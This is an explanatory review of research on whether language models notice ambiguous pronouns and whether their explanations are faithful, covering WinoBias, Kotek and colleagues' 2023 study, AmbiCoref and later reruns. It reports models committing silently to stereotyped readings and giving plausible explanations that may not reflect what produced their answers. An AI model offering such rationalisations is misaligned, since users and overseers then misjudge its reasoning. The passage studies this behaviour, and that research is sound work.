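# Whether language models notice ambiguity unprompted and how faithful their explanations are

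## What makes a pronoun ambiguous, and what counts as noticing or explaining?

Anaphora is the use of a word, typically a pronoun, whose meaning depends on something mentioned earlier. In "John left. He said he was ill", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* entry, "he" depends on "John". A pronoun's referent is the person or thing a reader takes it to stand for, and its antecedent is the earlier phrase that names the referent. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of an error in this task. A Spanish newspaper article about a female professor used the verb "dice" without a pronoun, as Spanish allows, and a machine translation rendered it as "he says".

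Large language models have to work out what pronouns refer to when they answer questions about a text. Most pronouns are clear, but in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could be either person. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) used this sentence in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* to study how models link pronouns to occupations. A model that names one person may not mention the other reading, and the reason it gives may not be what produced its choice.

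### What settles a referent

Grammar sometimes determines what a pronoun refers to. In "Janet bought herself a bottle of fish sauce", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "herself" has to be Janet. If "herself" is replaced with "her", the pronoun cannot refer to Janet. Agreement can also rule out a reading. In "Maryam has a theorem. It is exciting", "it" is the theorem because English does not use "it" for a person like Maryam. But agreement does not help when "she" could refer to either a doctor or a nurse, because both nouns are singular and English nouns have no grammatical gender. A reader who feels that "she" goes better with "nurse" is drawing on beliefs about who becomes a nurse.

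In other sentences, the grammar allows two referents, but readers can choose one using their knowledge of the world. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Grammatically, "it" could be the suitcase, but anyone who knows how objects fit into containers will choose the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, built a test of machine intelligence out of such pairs. A Winograd schema has two parties, a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, a question about the referent, and a special word whose replacement reverses the answer. The replacement blocks shortcuts such as always picking the first noun, which gets one sentence of each pair wrong. The designers also excluded sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because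 they were pregnant", since a program could answer just by learning that "pregnant" goes with "women".

Winograd schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* reports Winograd's point that a translator into French would have to get this right, because the French word for "they" has a gender. The schemas are now obsolete as a test for machines. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that several systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019.

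In some sentences, neither grammar nor knowledge settles what the pronoun refers to. Levesque and colleagues came across one while trying to write a schema: "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition". Frank might be pleased at winning, or pleased for Bill. They judged the sentence too ambiguous for their purpose, but its ambiguity makes it useful for testing whether a model notices ambiguity. The sentence about the doctor and the nurse is ambiguous in the same way. The doctor could plausibly be ringing to ask why the nurse has not turned up for a shift, or ringing from a traffic jam to warn the nurse of a delay.

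Readers may still lean one way. Jurafsky and Martin list several tendencies that influence the choice, including a preference for the grammatical subject and an effect of the verb. In "John telephoned Bill. He lost the laptop", readers typically take "he" to be John, but if "criticized" replaces "telephoned", they typically take it to be Bill. Both tendencies favour the doctor in the example sentence. However, a reader may picture a senior colleague chasing a junior one, which favours the nurse. A reader who leans one way can still consistently grant that the other reading is possible.

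The border between the last two kinds of sentence is not sharp. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORRECT-DETECT*, concede that even the "unambiguous" sentences in their test material only favour one reading, and that more context could reverse it. Levesque and colleagues likewise allow that, in a bizarre town, the councillors could be the ones who advocate violence. So in practice a sentence is "ambiguous" when two readings are reasonable given the text at hand, and an "unambiguous" sentence may still have other logically possible readings.

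### Preferring one reading without registering two

Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, given the preceding text. Suppose that after the question "who was late?" a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "the nurse" and 0.3 to "the doctor". If the software always picks the most likely answer, every reply will name the nurse. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, about three replies in ten will name the doctor. Either way, each reply names one person and gives no sign that another answer was possible.

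Programs built only for coreference resolution show the same thing in a barer form. In the mention-ranking design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the program chooses an antecedent for the *i*-th expression in a text from the set

Y(i) = {1, …, i − 1, ε}

where the numbers stand for the earlier expressions and ε means "no antecedent". It gives each candidate a score s and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

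P(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σₖ exp(s(k)), with k running over all of Y(i).

For "she", the candidates are the doctor, the nurse and ε (no antecedent), with no option meaning "either the doctor or the nurse". The closest a program can come is to split the probability evenly between the two. But a poor program may also split it evenly between the trophy and the suitcase, where there is a right answer. The probabilities alone therefore don't show whether the sentence is ambiguous or the program failed to resolve it.

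A general language model has more freedom because it can also answer "it could be either", which has a probability like any other text. But a model can prefer the nurse without representing the other reading as possible, so we can't tell from a single reply of "the nurse" whether it does.

### Three senses of noticing

In the weakest sense of "noticing", the model encodes information about the ambiguity internally, even if it produces no text. Researchers test for this by recording the model's internal activations on ambiguous and clear sentences. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations, then check whether it can do so on new sentences. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes detected ambiguous questions with high accuracy, and that the signal was concentrated in a few neurons,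 or just one in Mistral 7B.

Acknowledgement on follow-up means the model agrees that another reading is possible when a user asks about it. For example, a user asks who was late, and the model answers "the nurse". The user then asks whether "she" could be the doctor, and the model answers yes.

The most demanding sense of noticing is unprompted flagging, where the model mentions the ambiguity in its first reply without being asked about it. It might answer that the sentence doesn't specify who was late, or that the nurse is more likely but the doctor is possible. It might also ask the user which person they meant. The opposite is silent commitment, where the model acts on one reading without indicating that it made a choice.

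If a model answers "the nurse was late" and accepts only when questioned that it could have been the doctor, it has acknowledged the ambiguity but failed to flag it. The second reply is weak evidence of how the model produced the first, because the follow-up question introduces the idea of another referent and the model's new answer draws on it.

A model can also encode an ambiguity without acknowledging it. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models from 2024 whether sentences were ambiguous, though the ambiguities did not involve pronouns. One set consisted of variations on sentences like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either the man or the woman may have the telescope. Averaged over eight wordings of the question, the models were right between 36% and 53% of the time on this set. About half the sentences were ambiguous,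 so the models did no better than chance. Yet linear probes on their activations reached 90% or more at some positions in the sentence.

That contrast deserves some caution because the probes used only 142 variants of the telescope sentence. In many of them, changing one noun changed the label, so that a sentence labeled ambiguous with "binoculars" was labeled clear with "book". A probe could score well by detecting whether the noun is something to look through, without detecting ambiguity itself. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The study shows how a model can notice ambiguity in one sense but not the other, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in current models.

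It also found a problem with acknowledgement. One of the four models, Gemma, answered yes to nearly everything. Such a model would agree that "she" might be the doctor, and also that "herself" might be somebody other than Janet. Flagging has the same weakness, since a model could attach an ambiguity warning to every pronoun. An admission or a warning therefore counts as noticing only if the model does not also give it when the sentence is clear.

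### Explanations, true and faithful

Models give reasons too, often at length. A post-hoc explanation is a reason that the model puts into words after it has answered. A chain of thought is reasoning that it writes out before the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the two orders as probabilities. Let x be the input, ŷ the answer and z the explanation, and read "~" as "drawn from". Explaining afterwards is then

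ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), followed by z ~ p(z | x, ŷ).

With a chain of thought r, the order is

r ~ p(r | x), followed by ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r).

In the post-hoc case, the model has already answered "the nurse" when it begins to explain. The explanation has to fit the sentence and the answer, but nothing in the formula ties it to what produced that answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer, because r comes first and ŷ depends on it. But ŷ also depends directly on x, so a strong association between "she" and "nurse" could determine the answer regardless of the written reasoning. Sun warns that a coherent chain of thought may be a justification for an answer that other factors produced.

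Two standards for judging explanations are easily confused. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. To illustrate the danger of confusing them, the paper describes a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would be wrong to trust it. Such an explanation, which leaves out or replaces the real cause of the answer, is usually called a rationalisation.

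Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not rate faithfulness by reading explanations, since they would be rating plausibility instead. They also conclude that a measurement of faithfulness should not rely on the correct answers to the task, because a good explanation should give the causes of a prediction whether it is right or wrong.

An explanation can be faithful even if it is wrong about English. A model might always pick the noun nearest before the pronoun. Asked whether "she" refers to the doctor or the nurse, it answers "the nurse" and explains that a pronoun refers to the nearest noun before it. English has no such rule, but the explanation accurately describes how the model chose. If another model gave the same explanation but picked the nurse because it associates "she" with nursing, its explanation would be unfaithful.

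A counterfactual test can tell the two models apart by changing one feature of the input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Swapping the nouns gives "the nurse phoned the doctor because she was late". The model that follows the nearest noun will switch to "the doctor", while the model that follows the stereotype will still answer "the nurse". The second model may now explain that readers tend to take a pronoun to refer to the subject, which is true, but it chose the nurse because of the stereotype.

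| | Reason is true of English | Reason is false of English |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason produced the answer** | "Pronouns tend to refer to the subject", from a model that follows the subject | "A pronoun refers to the nearest noun", from a model that follows the nearest noun |
| **Something else produced the answer** | "Pronouns tend to refer to the subject", from a model that follows a stereotype | "A pronoun refers to the nearest noun", from a model that follows a stereotype |

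A grammar book is enough to place an explanation in the right column of this table, but placing it in the right row takes evidence about the model. That evidence is always indirect because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. A single swap can more easily expose an unfaithful explanation than confirm a faithful one, since something else might have changed the answer in the same way.

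Real models are also unlikely to follow one rule in every sentence. A model might take the pronoun to refer to the subject in most sentences but rely on a stereotype in those that mention nurses. The same stated reason would then be faithful in some replies and not in others. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be strictly faithful everywhere, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

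## Do models mention the ambiguity when asked who "she" is?

In 2023, Kotek and colleagues gave four language models sentences like the one about the doctor and the nurse. They asked who was late, and then whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. The models mentioned the ambiguity in about 5% of their first replies. When asked about the other reading, three models usually accepted it and the fourth usually rejected it.

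### WinoBias, the earlier test

The study adapted WinoBias, an older test of gender stereotypes in coreference resolution. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a set of 3,160 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas that refer to people by their occupations. Some of the sentences require knowledge of the world to resolve the pronoun. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" refers to the physician, as "he" would in its place. In others, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", grammar is enough to identify the referent.

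WinoBias tests whether a program is right as often when the answer goes against a stereotype as when it fits one. Zhao and colleagues classed jobs as male or female using US labour statistics, in which 90% of nurses were women. The three coreference programs they tested scored on average 21.1 points lower (out of 100) when the right answer went against the stereotype.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan ran the same test on chat models in April 2023. AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias* reports that GPT-4 was wrong on 26% of the questions whose correct answer went against the stereotype and 8% of those whose correct answer fit it. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 34% and 12%, respectively. Both models had probably seen WinoBias during training, since its sentences are public.

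These results show that the models relied on stereotypes, but they don't show whether the models notice ambiguity. A WinoBias question has a right answer, so a model that replied "it could be either" would be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan also told the models to reply with one word, and warned that this might exaggerate the bias by preventing a model from answering that the sentence was unclear.

In *gender bias in chatgpt*, Hadas Kotek (2023) began by asking ChatGPT who was late in "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late". The question has no right answer, because "she" could refer to either person. ChatGPT named the nurse, but when Kotek changed "she" to "he", it named the doctor. Kotek considered explanations other than gender bias, such as that "nurse" is the more recent noun, or that doctors are more likely to yell at nurses than the reverse. However, Kotek asked all the questions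 in one session, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

### How the study isolates a stereotype

For the full study, Kotek and colleagues wrote 15 sentence schemas. Each has one job that English speakers perceive as typically male and one they perceive as typically female, according to earlier surveys. Swapping the two nouns and swapping the pronoun turns each schema into four sentences, for 60 in total. The team gave each sentence to each model three times, always in a new session, for 180 sessions per model and 720 altogether.

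A typical prompt contained the sentence "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift" and a question about who was late. It didn't limit the length of the reply, so a model could answer that the sentence was ambiguous.

The four versions are useful because different ways of choosing a referent produce different patterns of answers. Kotek and colleagues set these out in a table, given here in slightly simplified form:

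| Sentence | Prefers the person with less power | Prefers the object | Prefers the subject | Follows the gender stereotype | Notices the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor phoned nurse, "she" | nurse | nurse | doctor | nurse | either |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "she" | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse | either |
| Doctor phoned nurse, "he" | nurse | nurse | doctor | doctor | either |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "he" | nurse | doctor | nurse | doctor | either |

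A model that picks the subject changes its answer when the nouns swap places. A model that picks the junior person as the one who was late names the nurse in all four versions. Only a model that follows the stereotype changes its answer when "she" becomes "he".

The first sentence alone would prove little, since three of the strategies lead to "nurse". The design also works for a model that mixes strategies. Each noun appears equally often as subject and object with each pronoun, so a preference for subjects or for junior staff affects the "she" and "he" sentences equally. Any difference between them must come from the link between the pronoun and the job.

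The swaps help less in interpreting how often models flag the ambiguity, because some schemas lean towards one reading. In one, a pilot speaks with a flight attendant, and then "She announced that the plane would be landing a little ahead of schedule". Either could make that announcement, but a reader might reasonably favour one and see no need to mention the other. Kotek and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' 5%.

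### What the models answered first

About 36 of the 720 replies (5%) mentioned the ambiguity, and nearly all the others named one of the two people. The fourth model named one person in more than 99% of its first replies, so it flagged the ambiguity at most once in 180 sessions. Replies that named one person are silent commitments as defined earlier, although some might have hedged by calling one reading more likely. The published categories wouldn't show this, because Kotek and colleagues sorted replies only into "female", "male" and "ambiguous", according to the job named.

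On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the sentence had "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it had "he". Whether a noun was the subject or the object made no statistically significant difference.

The models were more likely to take "he" to be a florist or a paralegal than to take "she" to be a pilot. Eleven of the fifteen male jobs, including doctor, pilot and professor, reached 20% of the choices with "he" but not with "she", while only seven female jobs showed the reverse pattern.

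The models were also consistent, giving the same answer all three times for 90% of the sentences. If a model had picked "nurse" with probability 0.7 and "doctor" with probability 0.3 each time, all three answers would have matched only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). So a user who suspected an ambiguity and asked again in a new session would usually have got the same answer, with no sign that the sentence could be read another way.

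Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with two rankings of the jobs, by how male or female people perceive them to be and by the actual share of men and women in the US workforce. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. For "he", τ was 0.67 with people's perceptions and 0.50 with the workforce figures. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46. The team concludes that the models follow perceptions more closely than facts, but the difference for "she" is very small.

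To check whether the models simply handled these sentences badly, the team added names that indicate gender, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse, because she was late". Half of these sentences went against the stereotype. The four models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun in 97% to 99% of 120 sentences, so they could connect "she" with a doctor when the name indicated a woman. Without the names, they relied on the stereotype and rarely mentioned that they lacked the information to decide.

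### What they answered when questioned

After each first reply, the team asked a fixed second question in the same session: "Could 'she' refer to the other person instead?", or the same with "he". The wording did not depend on which person the model had named. The replies differed widely:

| Model | Yes, the other person | No | Yes, but only someone not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
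| 2 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 26% | 72% | 2% |
| 4 | 85% | 2% | 13% |

The last column covers replies in which the model suggested that the pronoun might refer to a third person outside the sentence, but did not accept that it might refer to the other person named. That reading is possible but unlikely, and it is not the ambiguity the team was asking about.

In the abstract, Kotek and colleagues write that models recognise the ambiguity when explicitly prompted. That is a fair summary of models 1, 2 and 4, but model 3 rejected the other reading in about 130 of its 180 sessions. The body of the paper describes model 3 as an exception, though it is one of only four models tested.

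The fourth model almost never flagged the ambiguity unprompted, yet on follow-up it accepted the other reading more often than any other model. Kotek and colleagues saw no notable differences between the models' first replies, so nobody could have predicted from those replies that model 3 would usually reject the other reading and model 4 would usually accept it.

The team did not report asking the second question about clear sentences. The sentences with names would have made a good comparison. If John, the doctor, phones Mary, the nurse, "because she was late", a model should reject the suggestion that "she" is John. Without that comparison, an 85% rate of "yes" could partly come from a tendency to answer yes to everything, like Gemma's in the study of telescope sentences.

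The replies to the second question also contained reasons, many of them about grammar, and whether those reasons hold up is a separate matter.

### How far the results reach

Fifteen schemas are a small sample, and repeating each one in four versions does not make the situations more varied. All are in English and describe two people with contrasting jobs. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) avoids such carefully built prompts by having models write stories about people in various occupations and counting the characters' genders. That method measures stereotypes in freer writing, but it cannot show whether a model notices ambiguity, because the model is never given an ambiguous sentence to resolve.

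A bigger obstacle is that Kotek and colleagues do not name the models, describing them only as publicly available and published in 2023, so other researchers cannot test their successors and measure the change. The team also acknowledges that software around the models may have altered some replies before they reached the user, so the 5% figure describes how four products behaved in 2023.

### Partial reruns on later models

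No published study appears to have repeated the whole design, including the second question, on models released in 2025 or 2026. Several have repeated parts of it, mostly on models from 2024.

The most similar study, *Since Lawyers are Males* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), used 100 Hindi prompts with pairs of jobs and asked who was late, lost or angry. The Hindi pronoun in these sentences has no gender but the verb does, so the prompts varied the verb instead. GPT-4o acknowledged the ambiguity in 12.2% of cases and gave a stereotyped answer in the other 87.8%. Claude 3 Sonnet gave stereotyped answers in about 55%.

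The language and script made a large difference. On English translations of half the prompts, GPT-4o's rate of stereotyped answers fell to 33.4%. In Hindi, 46% of its replies were unbiased when the sentences were in the Latin alphabet, compared with 18.75% when the same sentences were in Devanagari. So we can't use the 12.2% for Hindi to estimate how often GPT-4o would flag an ambiguous pronoun in English, or to conclude that models have improved on the 5% from 2023.

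Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, kept both swaps and used Italian prompts. They collected 3,600 replies from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In their first prompt, two people "talked on the phone" because one of them was late. Neither noun is the caller, so a preference for subjects can't favor either one. When the pair was a manager and an assistant and the pronoun was "she", Gemini chose the assistant in all 296 replies the team could classify, and GPT-4o mini did so in 97%.

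Testing both pronouns, rather than a single sentence, showed two influences on how GPT-4o mini chose between a school principal and a teacher. It chose the teacher 68% of the time for "he" and 93% for "she". It favoured the junior person with either pronoun, and the gender stereotype strengthened that preference for "she".

The Italian study gives only weak evidence about whether models mention the ambiguity. Giachino and colleagues excluded fewer than 2% of the replies as too vague to classify, many of them just "She", so explicit mentions of the ambiguity must have been rare. But every prompt ended with a request for a short answer, meant to discourage evasive replies. A model following this instruction would likely give one name without further comment.

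Offering the models an "UNKNOWN" option did not help much either. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, took the WinoBias sentences that grammar does not settle and had models choose between the two jobs and "UNKNOWN". GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini chose "UNKNOWN" about 0.1% of the time. Many of these sentences do have a sensible answer, so a low rate is partly correct. However, changing the pronoun, which should have made no difference, shifted GPT-4o mini's choice of a job by 57 percentage points on average.

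Some small open models chose "UNKNOWN" far more often, up to 49% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat. These models may have been choosing almost at random, in which case their high rates aren't evidence that they noticed the ambiguity. Picking among three options at random would give 33%, and several of these models were close to that. The pronoun also had little effect on which job they chose.

Ko and colleagues also asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable reply to questions linking gender and occupation. Participants picked "Not Sure" only 25.5% of the time. The task differed from resolving a pronoun, but the result suggests that many users prefer a definite answer to a hedge. Kotek and colleagues, however, argue that naming one person without qualification is misleading, especially as users seldom ask a follow-up question.

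The evidence for more recent chatbots is anecdotal. *ftw-coreference*, a short teaching page based on Kotek's blog post, shows Gemini answering questions about a pilot and a flight attendant in August 2025. Gemini's answer changed when the pronoun changed but not when the nouns swapped places, which is the pattern a gender stereotype would produce. The page has only a handful of screenshots, so it cannot show how often this happens.

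Pronoun studies from 2026 mostly examine something other than whether models mention ambiguity. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) tests open models from 2024, including Qwen2.5, on WinoBias. It gives examples in which a model correctly chose the non-stereotypical job in an error-free sentence, but usually chose the stereotypical one when the sentence contained mistakes typical of language learners. Correct answers on error-free sentences may therefore hide a stereotype that reappears in writing with mistakes. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) uses German sentences whose referent is clear and requires models to choose one of four pronouns, so they cannot flag an ambiguity.

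*ProText* (2026), by Kotek, Bowler, Sonnenberg and Yang, tests models on a different task, rewriting text, and examines how they handle people's pronouns. In a post about the paper, Kotek reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed a person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she". When the original used "they" or no pronoun, both models frequently added "he" or "she", usually in line with a stereotype. They filled in a gender the text had left open, much as the 2023 models filled in who was late.

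The closest newer measurement of whether models flag ambiguity in English comes from Shore and colleagues, who used different sentences, such as "Matthew told Joshua that he offended the client". The Hindi, Italian and WinoBias studies asked no follow-up question, so they provide no newer figures to compare with the 2023 follow-up answers, of which 26% to 85% were "yes", depending on the model.

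## Can models tell ambiguous pronouns from clear ones?

Shore and colleagues tested whether two models from 2024 flag ambiguity only where it exists, using clear and ambiguous sentences. When they asked a plain question about each sentence, both models answered correctly for most of the clear ones but seldom mentioned that the others were ambiguous. When they mentioned ambiguity in the prompt, GPT-4o flagged most of the ambiguous sentences but stopped giving the right answer for most of the clear ones.

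### Pairs that differ in one phrase

The sentences come from a collection called AmbiCoref. Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023), in *AMBICOREF*, generated more than 96,000 of them from templates, in pairs that differ only in a verb phrase. The templates are of four types:

| Type | Clear version | Ambiguous version | Readers who chose the intended person in clear versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported event, pronoun as subject | Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian | Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian | 83.2% |
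| Reported event, pronoun as object | The aunt told Sarah that the daughter met with her | The aunt told Sarah that the daughter liked her | 91.9% |
| Reason | Abby called Jane because she wanted to apologize | Abby called Jane because she is leaving soon | 85.8% |
| Transfer | Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one | Daniel baked the boy a cake before he had lunch | 68.3% |

In the first clear sentence, "she" is Emily, because Jessica would already know whether she had seen Brian. In the ambiguous version, "she" could be either woman, because Emily might well tell Jessica that Jessica bored him, or admit to having bored him herself. The sentence about the doctor and the nurse resembles the "reason" type, but in AmbiCoref the two people have the same gender, so a model cannot choose between them by matching "she" to a typically female job.

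To check that readers perceive the difference, the team asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge 625 of the sentences, with three workers per sentence. Workers could answer that the pronoun definitely or probably referred to one person, definitely or probably referred to the other, or was mostly ambiguous. For the ambiguous versions, most answers were "probably" or "mostly ambiguous". For the transfer sentences, answers were spread almost evenly over the five options.

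Yuan and colleagues chose these workers with a screening test. They gave applicants ten sentences, five of them ambiguous, and kept the 100 who most often gave the intended answer. The human figures therefore come from people who had already shown that they would call an ambiguous pronoun ambiguous, not from a random sample of readers.

The team also ran five older coreference programs on the pairs. Four produced almost the same pattern of answers for the clear and ambiguous versions. The fifth, based on the SpanBERT model, changed its output somewhat more, but often by linking the pronoun to the other person.

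### Asking a plain question

Shore and colleagues gave 962 clear and 968 ambiguous AmbiCoref sentences to GPT-4o and to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They ran each sentence three times, for 5,790 replies per model. The simplest prompt contained only the sentence and a question such as "Who asked for more food?"

Llama named the intended person in 90.33% of the clear sentences, and GPT-4o in 87.70%. But the prompt did not mention ambiguity, and Llama flagged only 3.72% of the ambiguous sentences and GPT-4o 22.86%. GPT-4o's rate may not show progress on the 5% from 2023, because Shore and colleagues counted replies like "probably Matthew" as flags, while the 2023 study may have counted such replies as choosing the person named.

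The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the team instead asked "Who is 'she' referring to?", accuracy on the clear sentences fell to about 39% for both models. Llama sometimes answered as if asked to identify a famous person or literary character. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found more broadly that current models score well on standard coreference tests but often fail when the testing conditions change slightly. So the 3.72% and 22.86% describe two models given one prompt, and another neutral wording might have produced different rates.

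### Telling the models that a sentence might be ambiguous

The team then wrote five prompts that mentioned ambiguity, doubt or a lack of context, and let the model answer "Ambiguous" instead of giving a name. They gave two of these prompts to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

The results are easier to judge with a little arithmetic. Let D be the share of ambiguous sentences that a model flags and F the share of clear sentences that it flags. A model that tells the two kinds apart has a large gap, D − F, while one that flags at random has a gap of about zero. Shore and colleagues did not publish F for these prompts, but they did publish C, the share of clear sentences the model answered correctly. An answer of "Ambiguous" to a clear sentence is never correct, so F can be at most 1 − C. It follows that

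D − F ≥ D + C − 1.

The last column of this table gives that minimum in percentage points. A dash means that the published figures do not establish any gap.

| Model | What the prompt added | Ambiguous sentences flagged | Clear sentences correct | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Permission to answer "Ambiguous" | 83.37% | 41.93% | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 89.74% | 37.28% | 27.0 |
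| GPT-4o | Can the ambiguity be resolved? | 99.55% | 5.23% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | Is there any doubt? | 79.94% | 35.45% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | Think step by step about who it could be | 93.31% | 17.08% | 10.4 |
| o3 | Permission to answer "Ambiguous" | 73.17% | 41.55% | 14.7 |
| o3 | Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 84.47% | 36.04% | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Permission to answer "Ambiguous" | 5.54% | 86.17% | – |
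| Llama 3.1 | Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 44.35% | 61.47% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Can the ambiguity be resolved? | 24.86% | 63.79% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | Is there any doubt? | 3.51% | 85.41% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | Think step by step about who it could be | 75.17% | 42.90% | 18.1 |

Shore and colleagues conclude that models can resolve clear pronouns or detect ambiguous ones, but can't do both well at once. No prompt brought any of the three models above 50% on both measures. When both were allowed to answer "Ambiguous", GPT-4o flagged most of the ambiguous sentences, while Llama kept naming people.

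Any imperfect detector that catches more ambiguous sentences will also flag more clear ones by mistake, so the size of the gap between the two rates is more informative than the trade-off itself. With its best prompt, GPT-4o flagged ambiguous sentences at least 27 percentage points more often than clear ones, so it could distinguish them to some extent. But it also got more than 60% of the clear sentences wrong with that prompt. Most of those errors were probably replies of "Ambiguous", since it had named the right person 87.70% of the time when asked the plain question.

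The lowest accuracy figures are partly due to the prompts. "Can the ambiguity here be resolved" presupposes that there is an ambiguity, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 5.23% with that wording. The step-by-step prompt told the model to check whether only one person "could logically be the answer", but AmbiCoref's clear sentences favour one reading without ruling out the other, so usually both people could be. For example, Abby might have called Jane because Jane wanted to apologize and had asked for a call. A model that followed these instructions literally would call the clear sentences ambiguous, which would be scored as an error.

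With the same two prompts, the reasoning model o3 flagged fewer of the ambiguous sentences than GPT-4o and was slightly less accurate on the clear ones. No published study appears to have run AmbiCoref on models released in 2026.

Shore and colleagues suspect the cause is training and testing that reward confident guesses and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They did not test this explanation, but they expect models to improve quickly if developers change those incentives.

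### How much better are people?

Shore and colleagues report that the human workers flagged 78.47% of the ambiguous sentences and were right about 76.77% of the clear ones. Those figures would put people far ahead of every model in the table, but the scoring favoured the workers because they could answer "probably". The answer "probably Emily" counted as detecting the ambiguity in an ambiguous sentence, and as correct in a clear sentence where the pronoun referred to Emily.

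A worker who always answered "probably" and named the first person mentioned would detect 100% of the ambiguous sentences. The worker would also be right about the clear sentences in at least three of the four types, which make up 75% of the clear sentences in the set. These scores are about as good as the real human ones, even though the worker would have treated every sentence alike. The models could not combine a name with "probably" in the ambiguity prompts, where they had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous".

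A stricter count treats "probably" as a sign of doubt in both kinds of sentence. Human accuracy on the clear sentences then falls to 50.94%. By the same arithmetic, people expressed doubt about ambiguous sentences at least 29.4 percentage points more often than about clear ones. The highest such minimum for GPT-4o was 27.0 points. Both real gaps could be larger, but these figures no longer show that people are far ahead of GPT-4o.

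In a fairer comparison, the models received the same instructions and five options as the workers. If "probably" counts as correct, GPT-4o answered 79.52% of the clear sentences correctly, slightly more than people did, while Llama answered only 43.07% correctly. But when the sentences were ambiguous, people chose "mostly ambiguous" much more often, whereas GPT-4o chose it only slightly more often and Llama's answers hardly changed.

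Agreement rates show the same pattern. Three workers gave the same answer for 21.61% of the clear sentences and 9.38% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 43.46% and 40.40% respectively, and Llama for 25.66% and 23.59%. The levels are not comparable, because three people naturally disagree more than one model does with itself. The drop from clear to ambiguous sentences is more meaningful. Ambiguity made the workers disagree much more but had little effect on the models' consistency.

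So the percentages overstate the human lead, but people still seem to have been more sensitive than these two models to the difference between ambiguous and clear pronouns. This may be less true of ordinary readers, because Yuan and colleagues had selected their workers for this skill.

In the five-option experiment, GPT-4o added an unrequested explanation to 14.57% of its replies to ambiguous sentences and 10.91% of its replies to clear ones. On the clear sentences, it was right in 29.5% of the replies with an explanation and 45.1% of those without. An unrequested explanation was thus a weak sign that the model was having trouble. Llama added an explanation about two thirds of the time, whether or not the sentence was ambiguous.

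Accuracy also varied by gender, even though both people in each sentence were the same gender. On the strict count, GPT-4o got 52.31% of the clear sentences with men right and 34.89% of those with women. Llama had a similar gap, but the human workers' gap was less than four percentage points.

The labels are also uncertain. Shore and colleagues list "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him" as ambiguous. But under the rule Yuan and colleagues used to build the collection, a pronoun that is the object of "bored" should refer to the person speaking, here Matthew, so the sentence should be clear.

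### Ambiguity that does not come from pronouns alone

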